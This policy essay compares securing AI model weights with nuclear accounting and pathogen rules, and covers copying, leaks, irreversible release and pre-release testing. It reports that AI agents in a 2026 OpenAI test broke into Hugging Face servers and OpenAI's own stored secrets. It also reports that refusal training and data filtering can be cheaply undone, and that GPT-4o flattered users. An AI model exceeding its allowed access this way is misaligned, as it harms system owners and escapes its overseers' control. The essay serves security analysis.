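Now suppose a company holds one authorised copy of a model's weights. It receives and sends no copies during the year, but a thief copies the file. At the end of the year an inspector finds the original where it should be:

1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

If someone steals a model by copying it, an inventory will still show nothing missing. Even if an inspector computed the file's hash to confirm that every bit was in place, the result would be the same before and after the theft.

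A plutonium thief has to hide a shortage. The IAEA lists the usual methods, which include falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there. Inspectors can look for signs of each. Copying model weights leaves no shortage, so the only evidence is in the records of who opened the file and what data left the building. If those records are incomplete, checking the original weights again won't show whether someone copied them.

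Even a daily check could easily come too late. A fast link can carry a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes, and a stolen model needs no conversion before it can be used.

### How well the physical accounts work

Nuclear accounts are themselves far from exact, especially at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and extract the plutonium. Japan's plant at Rokkasho has a design output of 8 tons of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent when such a plant closes its books. Taking the output as 8 metric tonnes, that comes to

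8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities.

A loss has to be considerably larger than this before inspectors can be confident that it is real. The usual standard is a 95 per cent chance of catching a true loss with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Each of those two requirements adds 1.645 standard deviations, so the loss must reach 3.29 times the uncertainty. Lyman cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT that put the threshold for Rokkasho at 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, if the operator took stock once a year. Closing the books every month would help, because the error would then apply to a month's output:

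3.29 × 0.01 × (8,000 kg ÷ 12) ≈ 22 kg

That is still almost three significant quantities, and the figure is optimistic because shortening the accounting period does not reduce the amount stuck in pipes and tanks.

In January 2003, for example, government scientists said that Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai had yielded 206 kg less plutonium than it should have since 1977. In April the government cut the figure to 59 kg, and The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the science ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out theft. Officials attributed most of the difference to liquid waste, with smaller amounts left in the fuel's metal casing or lost to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known those amounts so precisely.

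At a fuel factory on the same site, powder clung to the equipment, and by 1994 the operator could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work cabinets and measure what was inside. The operator resisted until an outside group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996, it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

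Insiders can exploit such margins. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months, in portions small enough to pass as normal processing losses. His employer did not notice, and the police caught him by chance.

*IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, concluded that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants in time. The project wanted countries to stop building such plants. Lyman is also a critic, but he argues for better accountancy and credits it with a notable success. In 2005 a pipe at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety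 indicators were malfunctioning, and the first warning came from the staff who kept the nuclear accounts, eight months after the leak had started.

Accountancy for plutonium is therefore slow and imprecise, but it limits how much can disappear unnoticed. A thief who took 200 kg from Rokkasho in a month would leave a gap that measurement error could not plausibly explain. Even the most careful accounts of a file do not limit how much can be copied unnoticed.

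Even this imperfect result takes a great deal of work. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how the IAEA kept an inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever the Tokai reprocessing plant was running, and sent more for monthly checks. At Rokkasho, the IAEA reviewed hundreds of vessels and selected almost 100 for special attention, and inspectors watched three full calibrations for the most important ones. The report's main lesson from Tokai is to design the safeguards together with the plant. Early attempts to add them to the finished building had been unusable or inadequate, and an automatic sampling system would have been too intrusive and expensive to install.

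### Why pathogen rules rely less on counting

Pathogens are physical, like plutonium, but can be copied, like files, since a thief can grow a new stock from a stolen trace. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a review of the American rules on these agents, concluded that relying too heavily on counting vials was counterproductive because it gave a false sense of security. It preferred controlling who could reach the stocks and recording which agents a laboratory had and where it kept them. It also objected to applying the same security rules to all of the more than 80 listed agents, and recommended grading them by risk.

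American laboratories still have to keep an inventory. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* asks for a record of every pathogen sample in long-term storage, and of any animal or plant exposed to one. The record must also show whether the laboratory eventually used up, transferred or destroyed the sample. The rules are strictest about quantity for toxins such as ricin, whose quantity is informative because they are poisons and do not multiply. A laboratory has to account for all of its toxins, regardless of the amount.

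According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, laboratories must audit their stored samples when a collection moves, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss.

Most of the security rules concern people and physical access. Cleaners and repair staff without government approval need an escort if they could come into contact with the agents. Freezers have locks, and chain-of-custody documents accompany any sample that moves between rooms under different control. Staff may not share keys or passwords, and they must immediately report suspicious behaviour, lost keys and any sign that someone has altered the inventory or the records of use.

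Stricter rules have applied since 2012 to "Tier 1" agents, which regulators consider the most dangerous. A laboratory must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards, and colleagues are expected to report concerns. The laboratory must also have at least three barriers around the agents. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. Anyone who works unescorted with the smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

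In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He died before any trial, and a later expert review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, he was an insider with permission to work with the bacterium and could grow what he needed, so counting vials would have been of little use.

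### What can replace a count for weights

Controls on weights can borrow more from the pathogen rules than from plutonium accounts. The basic step is to limit the number of authorised copies. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, note that weights "can be centralized and secured", whereas technical know-how is spread across documents and people's heads. A developer can keep a register of each copy's location, purpose and responsible person, and can delete copies that nobody needs. The register cannot show that no other copies exist, but it makes any unlisted copy on the company's machines a violation in itself, which staff can search for and remove.

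Keeping few copies also means keeping them in few places. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected the weights to move to data centres.

An access log does for weights roughly what an electronic seal does for a drum of plutonium. It records who opened the file, when, and from which machine. The log is useful only if the people whose actions it records cannot edit it and somebody reads it. The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows why the reading matters. According to his indictment, he began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. Google's own copies stayed in place, so no files were missing. His network history recorded the uploads, but Google searched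 it only after learning, at the end of 2023, that he had presented himself to investors in China as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Limits on outgoing data make use of the fact that weights are large. A long text answer might take up 5 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as much data as 200 million answers. If a developer caps the data leaving a secure site at one megabyte a second, a full copy takes

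10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds,

or more than eleven days, instead of 13 minutes. This works like the barriers around a Tier 1 pathogen, which only have to hold an intruder up until the guards arrive. The cap is cheap at a site that sends out little except text. It is a real burden at a site that produces video or exchanges data with other sites during training.

Staff vetting and two-person approval guard against misuse by people with legitimate access. Under two-person approval, nobody can move or export the weights alone, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague. Vetting takes time and excludes some good researchers, though, and needing a second approval slows routine work, which tempts people to approve requests without reading them.

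AI researchers often discuss secrecy's discouraging record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as the project's at Los Alamos. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work is also in the review, warn that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that countries need to cooperate.

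Ord's conclusion applies less strongly to weights. A physicist could carry the idea of an implosion bomb out of Los Alamos in his head, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. A thief has to send a large file over a network or carry it out on a storage device, and the developer can monitor both routes.

Guarding a model's weights gives less protection if the methods used to train it leak. A rival that learns how the model was made and can afford the chips can train its own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge could escape, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the complete method. A developer that secures its weights but lets its methods circulate is still protected against thieves who could never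 afford to train a model, but it only delays a well-funded competitor.

### How secure the laboratories are

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gave developers and governments a common scale for this kind of security. It defines five levels by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 2 against professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. The team also found 38 distinct types of attack, according to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author.

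A scale based on attackers suits model weights because a copy is worth the same however the thief got it. One weak point can defeat the other protections, so a company cannot reach level 3 by doing well on most items of a checklist. But nobody can measure the level directly, because a laboratory that has never detected a theft may be secure or may have missed one.

Laboratories do not publish where they stand on the scale, as the speaker in *Security* observes, so outsiders have to infer it. The most specific statement by a company came in May 2025, when Anthropic announced stricter protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data, but said they were not intended to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Its stated goal for protection against insiders therefore seems lower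 than RAND's level 3.

A July 2026 incident at OpenAI is less reassuring. During a security test, AI agents that the company was evaluating broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), they ran code on 41 of its production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means passwords and access keys. An intruder with such keys can pass for an authorised user, so an access log would record the wrong name. The agents were also a kind of insider, because OpenAI itself had set them to work, and staff vetting does not cover them.

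These cases cover only two companies at two moments, and neither was a test against RAND's levels. They are consistent with Bengio and colleagues' judgement that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Nothing here suggests that a leading laboratory has reached level 5.

The demands of the top levels help explain why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the 2024 scale to technical know-how and found that the lower levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. Protection against highly capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, separate supply chains, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of this might need government support and years of preparation. These are serious sacrifices for a company that competes on speed and recruits internationally. A government that wants this protection will probably have to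 require it or help pay for it. It would also have to start early because, as Tokai showed, security measures are hard to add to a finished building.

### What happens with many holders

Developers have good reasons to keep weights in more than one place. Users get faster answers from a nearby data centre, a second site keeps the service running when the first fails, and some governments want models to run inside their own countries. But each additional site is another place from which someone can steal the whole model.

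Suppose that 50 sites hold a copy, that the chance of a theft at each is 1 per cent a year, and that the sites are independent of one another. The chance that all of them get through the year is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

For a physical stock divided evenly among the same sites, each holds 2 per cent. The expected loss is

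50 × 0.01 × 2 per cent = 1 per cent of the stock a year,

which is the same as if all of it were at one site. With weights, one theft gives away the entire model.

| Sites | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in five years | Expected yearly loss of a physical stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 1% |

The expected loss can understate the danger of theft from physical stocks. Two per cent of 8 tonnes of plutonium is 160 kg, or 20 significant quantities, so a single theft could be catastrophic. But the owner would still have every reason to guard the other 98 per cent. After a theft of model weights, guarding the remaining 49 copies achieves much less, because the thief can duplicate the stolen copy.

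To bring the combined risk for 50 sites back down to 1 per cent a year, each site would need a yearly risk of about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. Average security is also a poor guide to the combined risk, because one weak site can account for most of it. If 49 sites each had a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and one had a risk of 10 per cent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 14 per cent. A licensing authority should therefore set a minimum standard for every holder and check the weakest ones first.

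Real sites often run the same software, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. If each site's own risk stays at 1 per cent, thefts then tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one is lower than the 39 per cent calculated for independent sites. Losing many sites at once would be far worse than losing one for a physical stock, but it makes little difference for weights.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If 200 employees can copy the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. With 20 such employees, it is about 2 per cent. Cutting the number of people with access is one of the few measures that lower the risk without new technology.

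Two early leaks came from outside recipients whom the developers could not supervise, rather than from break-ins. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. That copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the model. Watermarks can help a developer work out whose copy leaked and may make recipients more careful, but they do not bring the copy back.

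### Whether anyone can show that no hidden copy exists

A treaty or licence may require a developer to delete a model or keep it only at certain sites. An inspector can confirm that the declared copies are where they should be, but also has to ask whether there are undeclared copies.

The IAEA faced the same question in the early 1990s, when it learned that some countries had nuclear material and activities they had not declared, even though their declared accounts were under full inspection. It then began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Since 1999 it has stated, for some countries, that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. As the IAEA defines it, this conclusion rests on finding no indications of undeclared material or activities, so it is a judgement based on a thorough search.

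The search has a fair chance of success because making nuclear material leaves evidence. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloth and look for microscopic particles that show what a plant has handled. They can also calculate the most a plant could have produced from its size and how long it ran. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its uranium, the IAEA compared the declaration with years of operating records from the country's enrichment plant.

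No similar reasoning can establish a maximum number of copies of a model. Training records show when the weights came into existence, but copying the weights uses up no material and leaves no particles. A copy fits on a pocket-sized disk.

Inspectors could obtain a narrower assurance that a particular server no longer holds the weights. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a test called a proof of secure erasure. The inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its entire memory, and the device has to show that it has stored all of it. If the inspector knows the size of the memory and the device cannot get outside help, a device that passes must have overwritten whatever was there before. Such a test would not rule out copies stored elsewhere.

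Checks on declarations are weak even for the training runs that create models. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for how much computing they use, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A model from an undisclosed run would not appear on any register of copies. Ansari argues that hardware for checking AI agreements should aim to make cheating visible, as the IAEA does, because making it impossible is unrealistic.

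Inspectors can meet that standard for weights mainly when somebody uses the weights on a large scale. A large service needs chips and electricity that inspectors can look for, whereas a stored copy draws no power. Inspectors may therefore be able to say with reasonable confidence that nobody is running a large undeclared service in the places they can observe, but they cannot certify that nobody has kept the file.

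## Deciding on release when copies cannot be recalled

People who control physical goods can often correct a mistake after releasing them, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the decision whether to publish and from how the developer prepares the model beforehand.

### Recalling physical goods

On 7 July 2023 workers at an army depot in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with sarin, the last weapon in America's declared chemical stockpile. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had now destroyed every weapon they had declared, under OPCW verification. This took eleven years longer than the convention allowed, and it did not cover weapons that states had hidden. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, three years after Syria gave up its declared stock, but the weapons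 that members did destroy can no longer be used.

A recall of a physical product can remove most of the danger without recovering every unit. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone because some batteries caught fire, and by January 2017 it had recovered more than 96 per cent of about three million phones, leaving at most 120,000 unrecovered. If three million people had downloaded a file and 96 per cent of them deleted it, any one of the other 120,000 could still post it again for everyone.

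### Files that nobody could take back

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted the design files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to remove the files because posting them might have been an unlicensed export. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. The legal dispute over whether the group could post them again went on for years, while anyone who wanted them could find copies on file-sharing sites.

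EternalBlue was a tool that the US National Security Agency built to break into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. On 12 May, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A second attack, NotPetya, followed in June, and the White House later put its damage at $10 billion. Nobody could withdraw the tool, but owners could protect their computers with a patch that Microsoft had released a month before the leak. An exploit becomes less useful as people fix the flaw it attacks, but a capable AI model can look for new flaws, so no single patch can protect against it.

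When Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, the company asked hosting sites to remove the copies. Within about a week, a programmer had published software that ran the model on a laptop. The model was weak by later standards, and Meta offered the next version for download that July.

Microsoft researchers published the weights of the model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took them down about a day later, saying they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the files under a licence that allowed redistribution, and they posted them again, so Microsoft could no longer withdraw the model even if it failed the test.

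More recent withdrawals show that a developer can fully cut off access to a model only while it alone holds the weights. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from a website where people could try it, after a US senator complained that it had invented a criminal accusation against her. The weights remained available for download. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, the company said it could comply in time only by disabling both models for every customer.

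*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. An April update to the hosted model GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it. The company acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it cannot add protections or revoke access after release.

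### Inspection before publication

Nuclear inspectors return to the same plant, so they may find on a later visit what they missed earlier. Testers can also keep studying an open-weight model after its release, but if they find a problem then, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public.

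This asymmetry gives waiting a value of its own. Suppose that a month of open access is worth 1 unit to users, that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm once public, and that the developer puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent. All three numbers are invented. Two months of further testing cost 2 units of lost benefit. The harm they avoid is

0.05 × 100 × the share of dangerous models that the tests catch.

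If the tests catch every dangerous model, waiting avoids 5 units of expected harm, against a loss of 2 units from the delay. The delay is worthwhile if the tests catch at least 40 per cent of dangerous models.

Now suppose the developer hosts the same model and can switch it off within a month of noticing trouble. If the 100 units of harm would build up evenly over 50 months, the expected loss from launching at once is only

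0.05 × 2 = 0.1 unit,

and a two-month delay isn't worth its cost. The advantage of hosting shrinks if the harm comes from a single disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, because the developer might notice only after it had begun.

Decisions to release open weights depend heavily on how good the tests are. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss before release is one of the most detailed public examples. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before it was released. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model until it refused almost no harmful requests, then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

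The altered model scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged that o3 did not give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The altered model was generally a little better at biology than the open-weight models already available, and the company published gpt-oss partly on that basis. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added.

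It is reasonable to compare a model's risk with that of models already available, because withholding it achieves little if an equally dangerous one is easy to get. But if every developer relies only on this comparison, small increases in risk can add up to a large one, so developers also need an absolute limit. Tse and colleagues argue that this limit should be stricter for open models than for hosted ones, because hosted models have other safeguards that reduce some of the risk.

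The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Published weights also stay in circulation while other people find better ways to get more out of them, so a test run in August 2025 could not include methods developed in 2027.

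### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

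That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details. It feared somebody could use the omitted details to recreate the virus. Critics replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry.

As a compromise, the board proposed giving the full papers only to people with a legitimate need for them. Nobody found a workable way to do this, because it would have meant deciding who qualified in dozens of countries, complying with several sets of export laws, and then keeping the details secret among many recipients. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board examined revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for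 Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, despite the usual exemption for basic research. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed the licence.

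The dispute ended in full publication, about half a year late, but it led governments to examine research earlier. In March 2012 the United States told its agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for any of seven types of experiment, such as making a disease easier to transmit. Officials could then raise concerns before a laboratory had a result to publish. An AI developer has a similar reason to decide early, since before training begins it can still change what a model will learn.

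Restricted access, the compromise that failed in biology, is easier with AI. A scientist who reads a restricted paper can pass on its method, so the restriction soon stops working. People who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so a developer can host the model first and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a version of this in which developers open a model in steps as evidence of its safety accumulates.

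OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February. When it released the full version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two graduates of Brown University had built a copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. A developer that delays release can lose control of when a model becomes available if others are able to repeat its work.

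### Taking files off the main sites

Removing a published file can still limit its use, because most people download models from a few large sites and will not search file-sharing networks for a copy that may contain malicious code.

The effect is probably greatest for very large models, because people without suitable machines depend on companies that run open-weight models for a fee. If those companies drop a model, they lose access to it. The smaller version of gpt-oss, by contrast, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who has saved the file can keep using it at home.

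Removal works best against harms that come from large numbers of casual users. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Making those models harder to find could reduce the amount produced, even if determined offenders keep their copies. Removal protects much less against one skilled group that wants to build a weapon, because such a group will search for remaining copies.

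### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it. One promising method is to filter the training data, removing texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not make it safer to publish, because users can train the refusals away.

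O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left one model's training data unfiltered. For the others, software searched the documents for terms associated with risky biology. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage. A gentler filter used a small AI model in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have dropped. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

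The team then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They discarded many of the standard multiple-choice questions, because a model that always picked the longest answer would get 46 per cent right. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

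Next the team tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a rival safeguard.

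The filtered models in the experiment could still answer the questions when given a passage containing the answer, such as one from a web search. A second safeguard helped with that, but no combination of safeguards held up when the model was both trained further and given such passages. The questions tested only factual knowledge, which is part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The models were far smaller and weaker than the leading open-weight models.

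Ten thousand steps cost little to run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. The paper's own experiment concerned specialised models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at predicting how such proteins behave and hardly affected their other work. The filter had more effect on larger models and cost more to undo, but even for the largest, with 3 billion parameters, about $80 of computing restored what the model had lost.

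Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical still. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and concluded that filtering may have added little or no resistance to tampering. They argue that a model that lacks information will not necessarily be slow to learn it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a more hopeful result in *DETER*. They went beyond filtering and actively suppressed a subject during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been filtered. They tested this on general medical knowledge and at a small scale, so it is too early to rely on it.

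OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The company filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology data sets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to be worse at biology than o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general performance and no such cut, but gpt-oss did no worse.

The two results are compatible if a model can learn a subject from half the material on it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it and accepted losing many harmless documents too. Casper and colleagues also suspect the details of the filtering matter, but they note that companies seldom disclose how much they removed. They think filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic. It is harder to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

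On present evidence, filtering training data keeps dangerous knowledge from people who download a model and use it without modification. Someone with technical skill and the right data can restore that knowledge for about the price of a good restaurant meal. Filtering is still a real improvement where the removed data are hard to find, and it leaves most of the model's uses intact, but it does not make an otherwise unacceptable release acceptable.

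### What people gain from open weights

Some benefits of releasing a model's weights are hard to get any other way. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims, repeat its experiments, and run the model without a reliable internet connection.

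Open weights also spread power, because small companies and poorer countries can build on a strong model without asking its maker for permission. The permanence that makes a dangerous release so serious benefits these users. No company or foreign government can take the model away from them, a protection that Anthropic's customers did not have in June 2026.

These benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they had to reason from older kinds of openness, such as open-source software. One econometric study attributes about 2.2 per cent of national output in the long run to open-source software. Models differ from most such software in their potential for misuse, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the benefits and little indication of the risks.

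Commentators disagree about whether openness makes computers safer. Krikorian argues that it has consistently favoured defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company defended itself with Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers have an advantage, at least in the short term.

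Both sides may be right about different defenders. A technology company with its own security staff can use a new model immediately, while a hospital that still runs old software gains little from it. Release benefits research and small countries whichever side is right, but most of those benefits would remain after a delay of a few months. The value of such a delay depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model.

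### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago the best closed model reached the best open-weight model's current score. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months on its general capability index. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year.

Government testers have obtained similar results. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was six months behind closed models in general ability, matching one from December 2025, and four months behind in hacking, matching one from February 2026.

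Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four months behind the frontier on short tasks and just under seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. For most of 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. Some researchers suspect that Z.ai partly relied on distilling American models to catch up, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

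The newest estimate, from Epoch AI in October 2026, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on hacking, and does not show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. The estimates use different tests, so their differences do not establish a trend. Together, they suggest that open models follow closed ones by four to seven months, depending on the skill. AISI warns that this pattern may not hold for the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

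These figures are relevant to foreign availability. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so an American rule against publishing weights would not bind their makers. It could still prevent an American company from publishing the world's most capable model and so reducing the lag to zero.

Some Chinese developers also delay releasing their models. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners examined the model during the delay. Z.ai then published it under a licence with almost no restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require registration for access to their strongest hacking models, with no end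 date.

### What a delay is worth

If a comparable model will soon appear elsewhere, a control on publication can only delay access to the model's capabilities. The delay lasts until the control ends or the comparable model appears, whichever comes first. For example, if a foreign developer publishes an equal model six months into a two-year ban, the ban delays access by only six months. For the other eighteen months, the ban still burdens users but gives them almost no protection.

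Those six months help even if nobody uses them, because attackers have to work with weaker tools until they end. They help more if defenders reduce the damage that the model can do once it arrives. According to Krikorian, by late May 2026 Anthropic had used its model Mythos Preview to find and disclose 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97, leaving 1,499 unpatched. Suppose that an open-weight model able to find the same flaws appears after a delay, and that maintainers patch at one of three invented rates. The table gives the number of flaws still unpatched when the model arrives.

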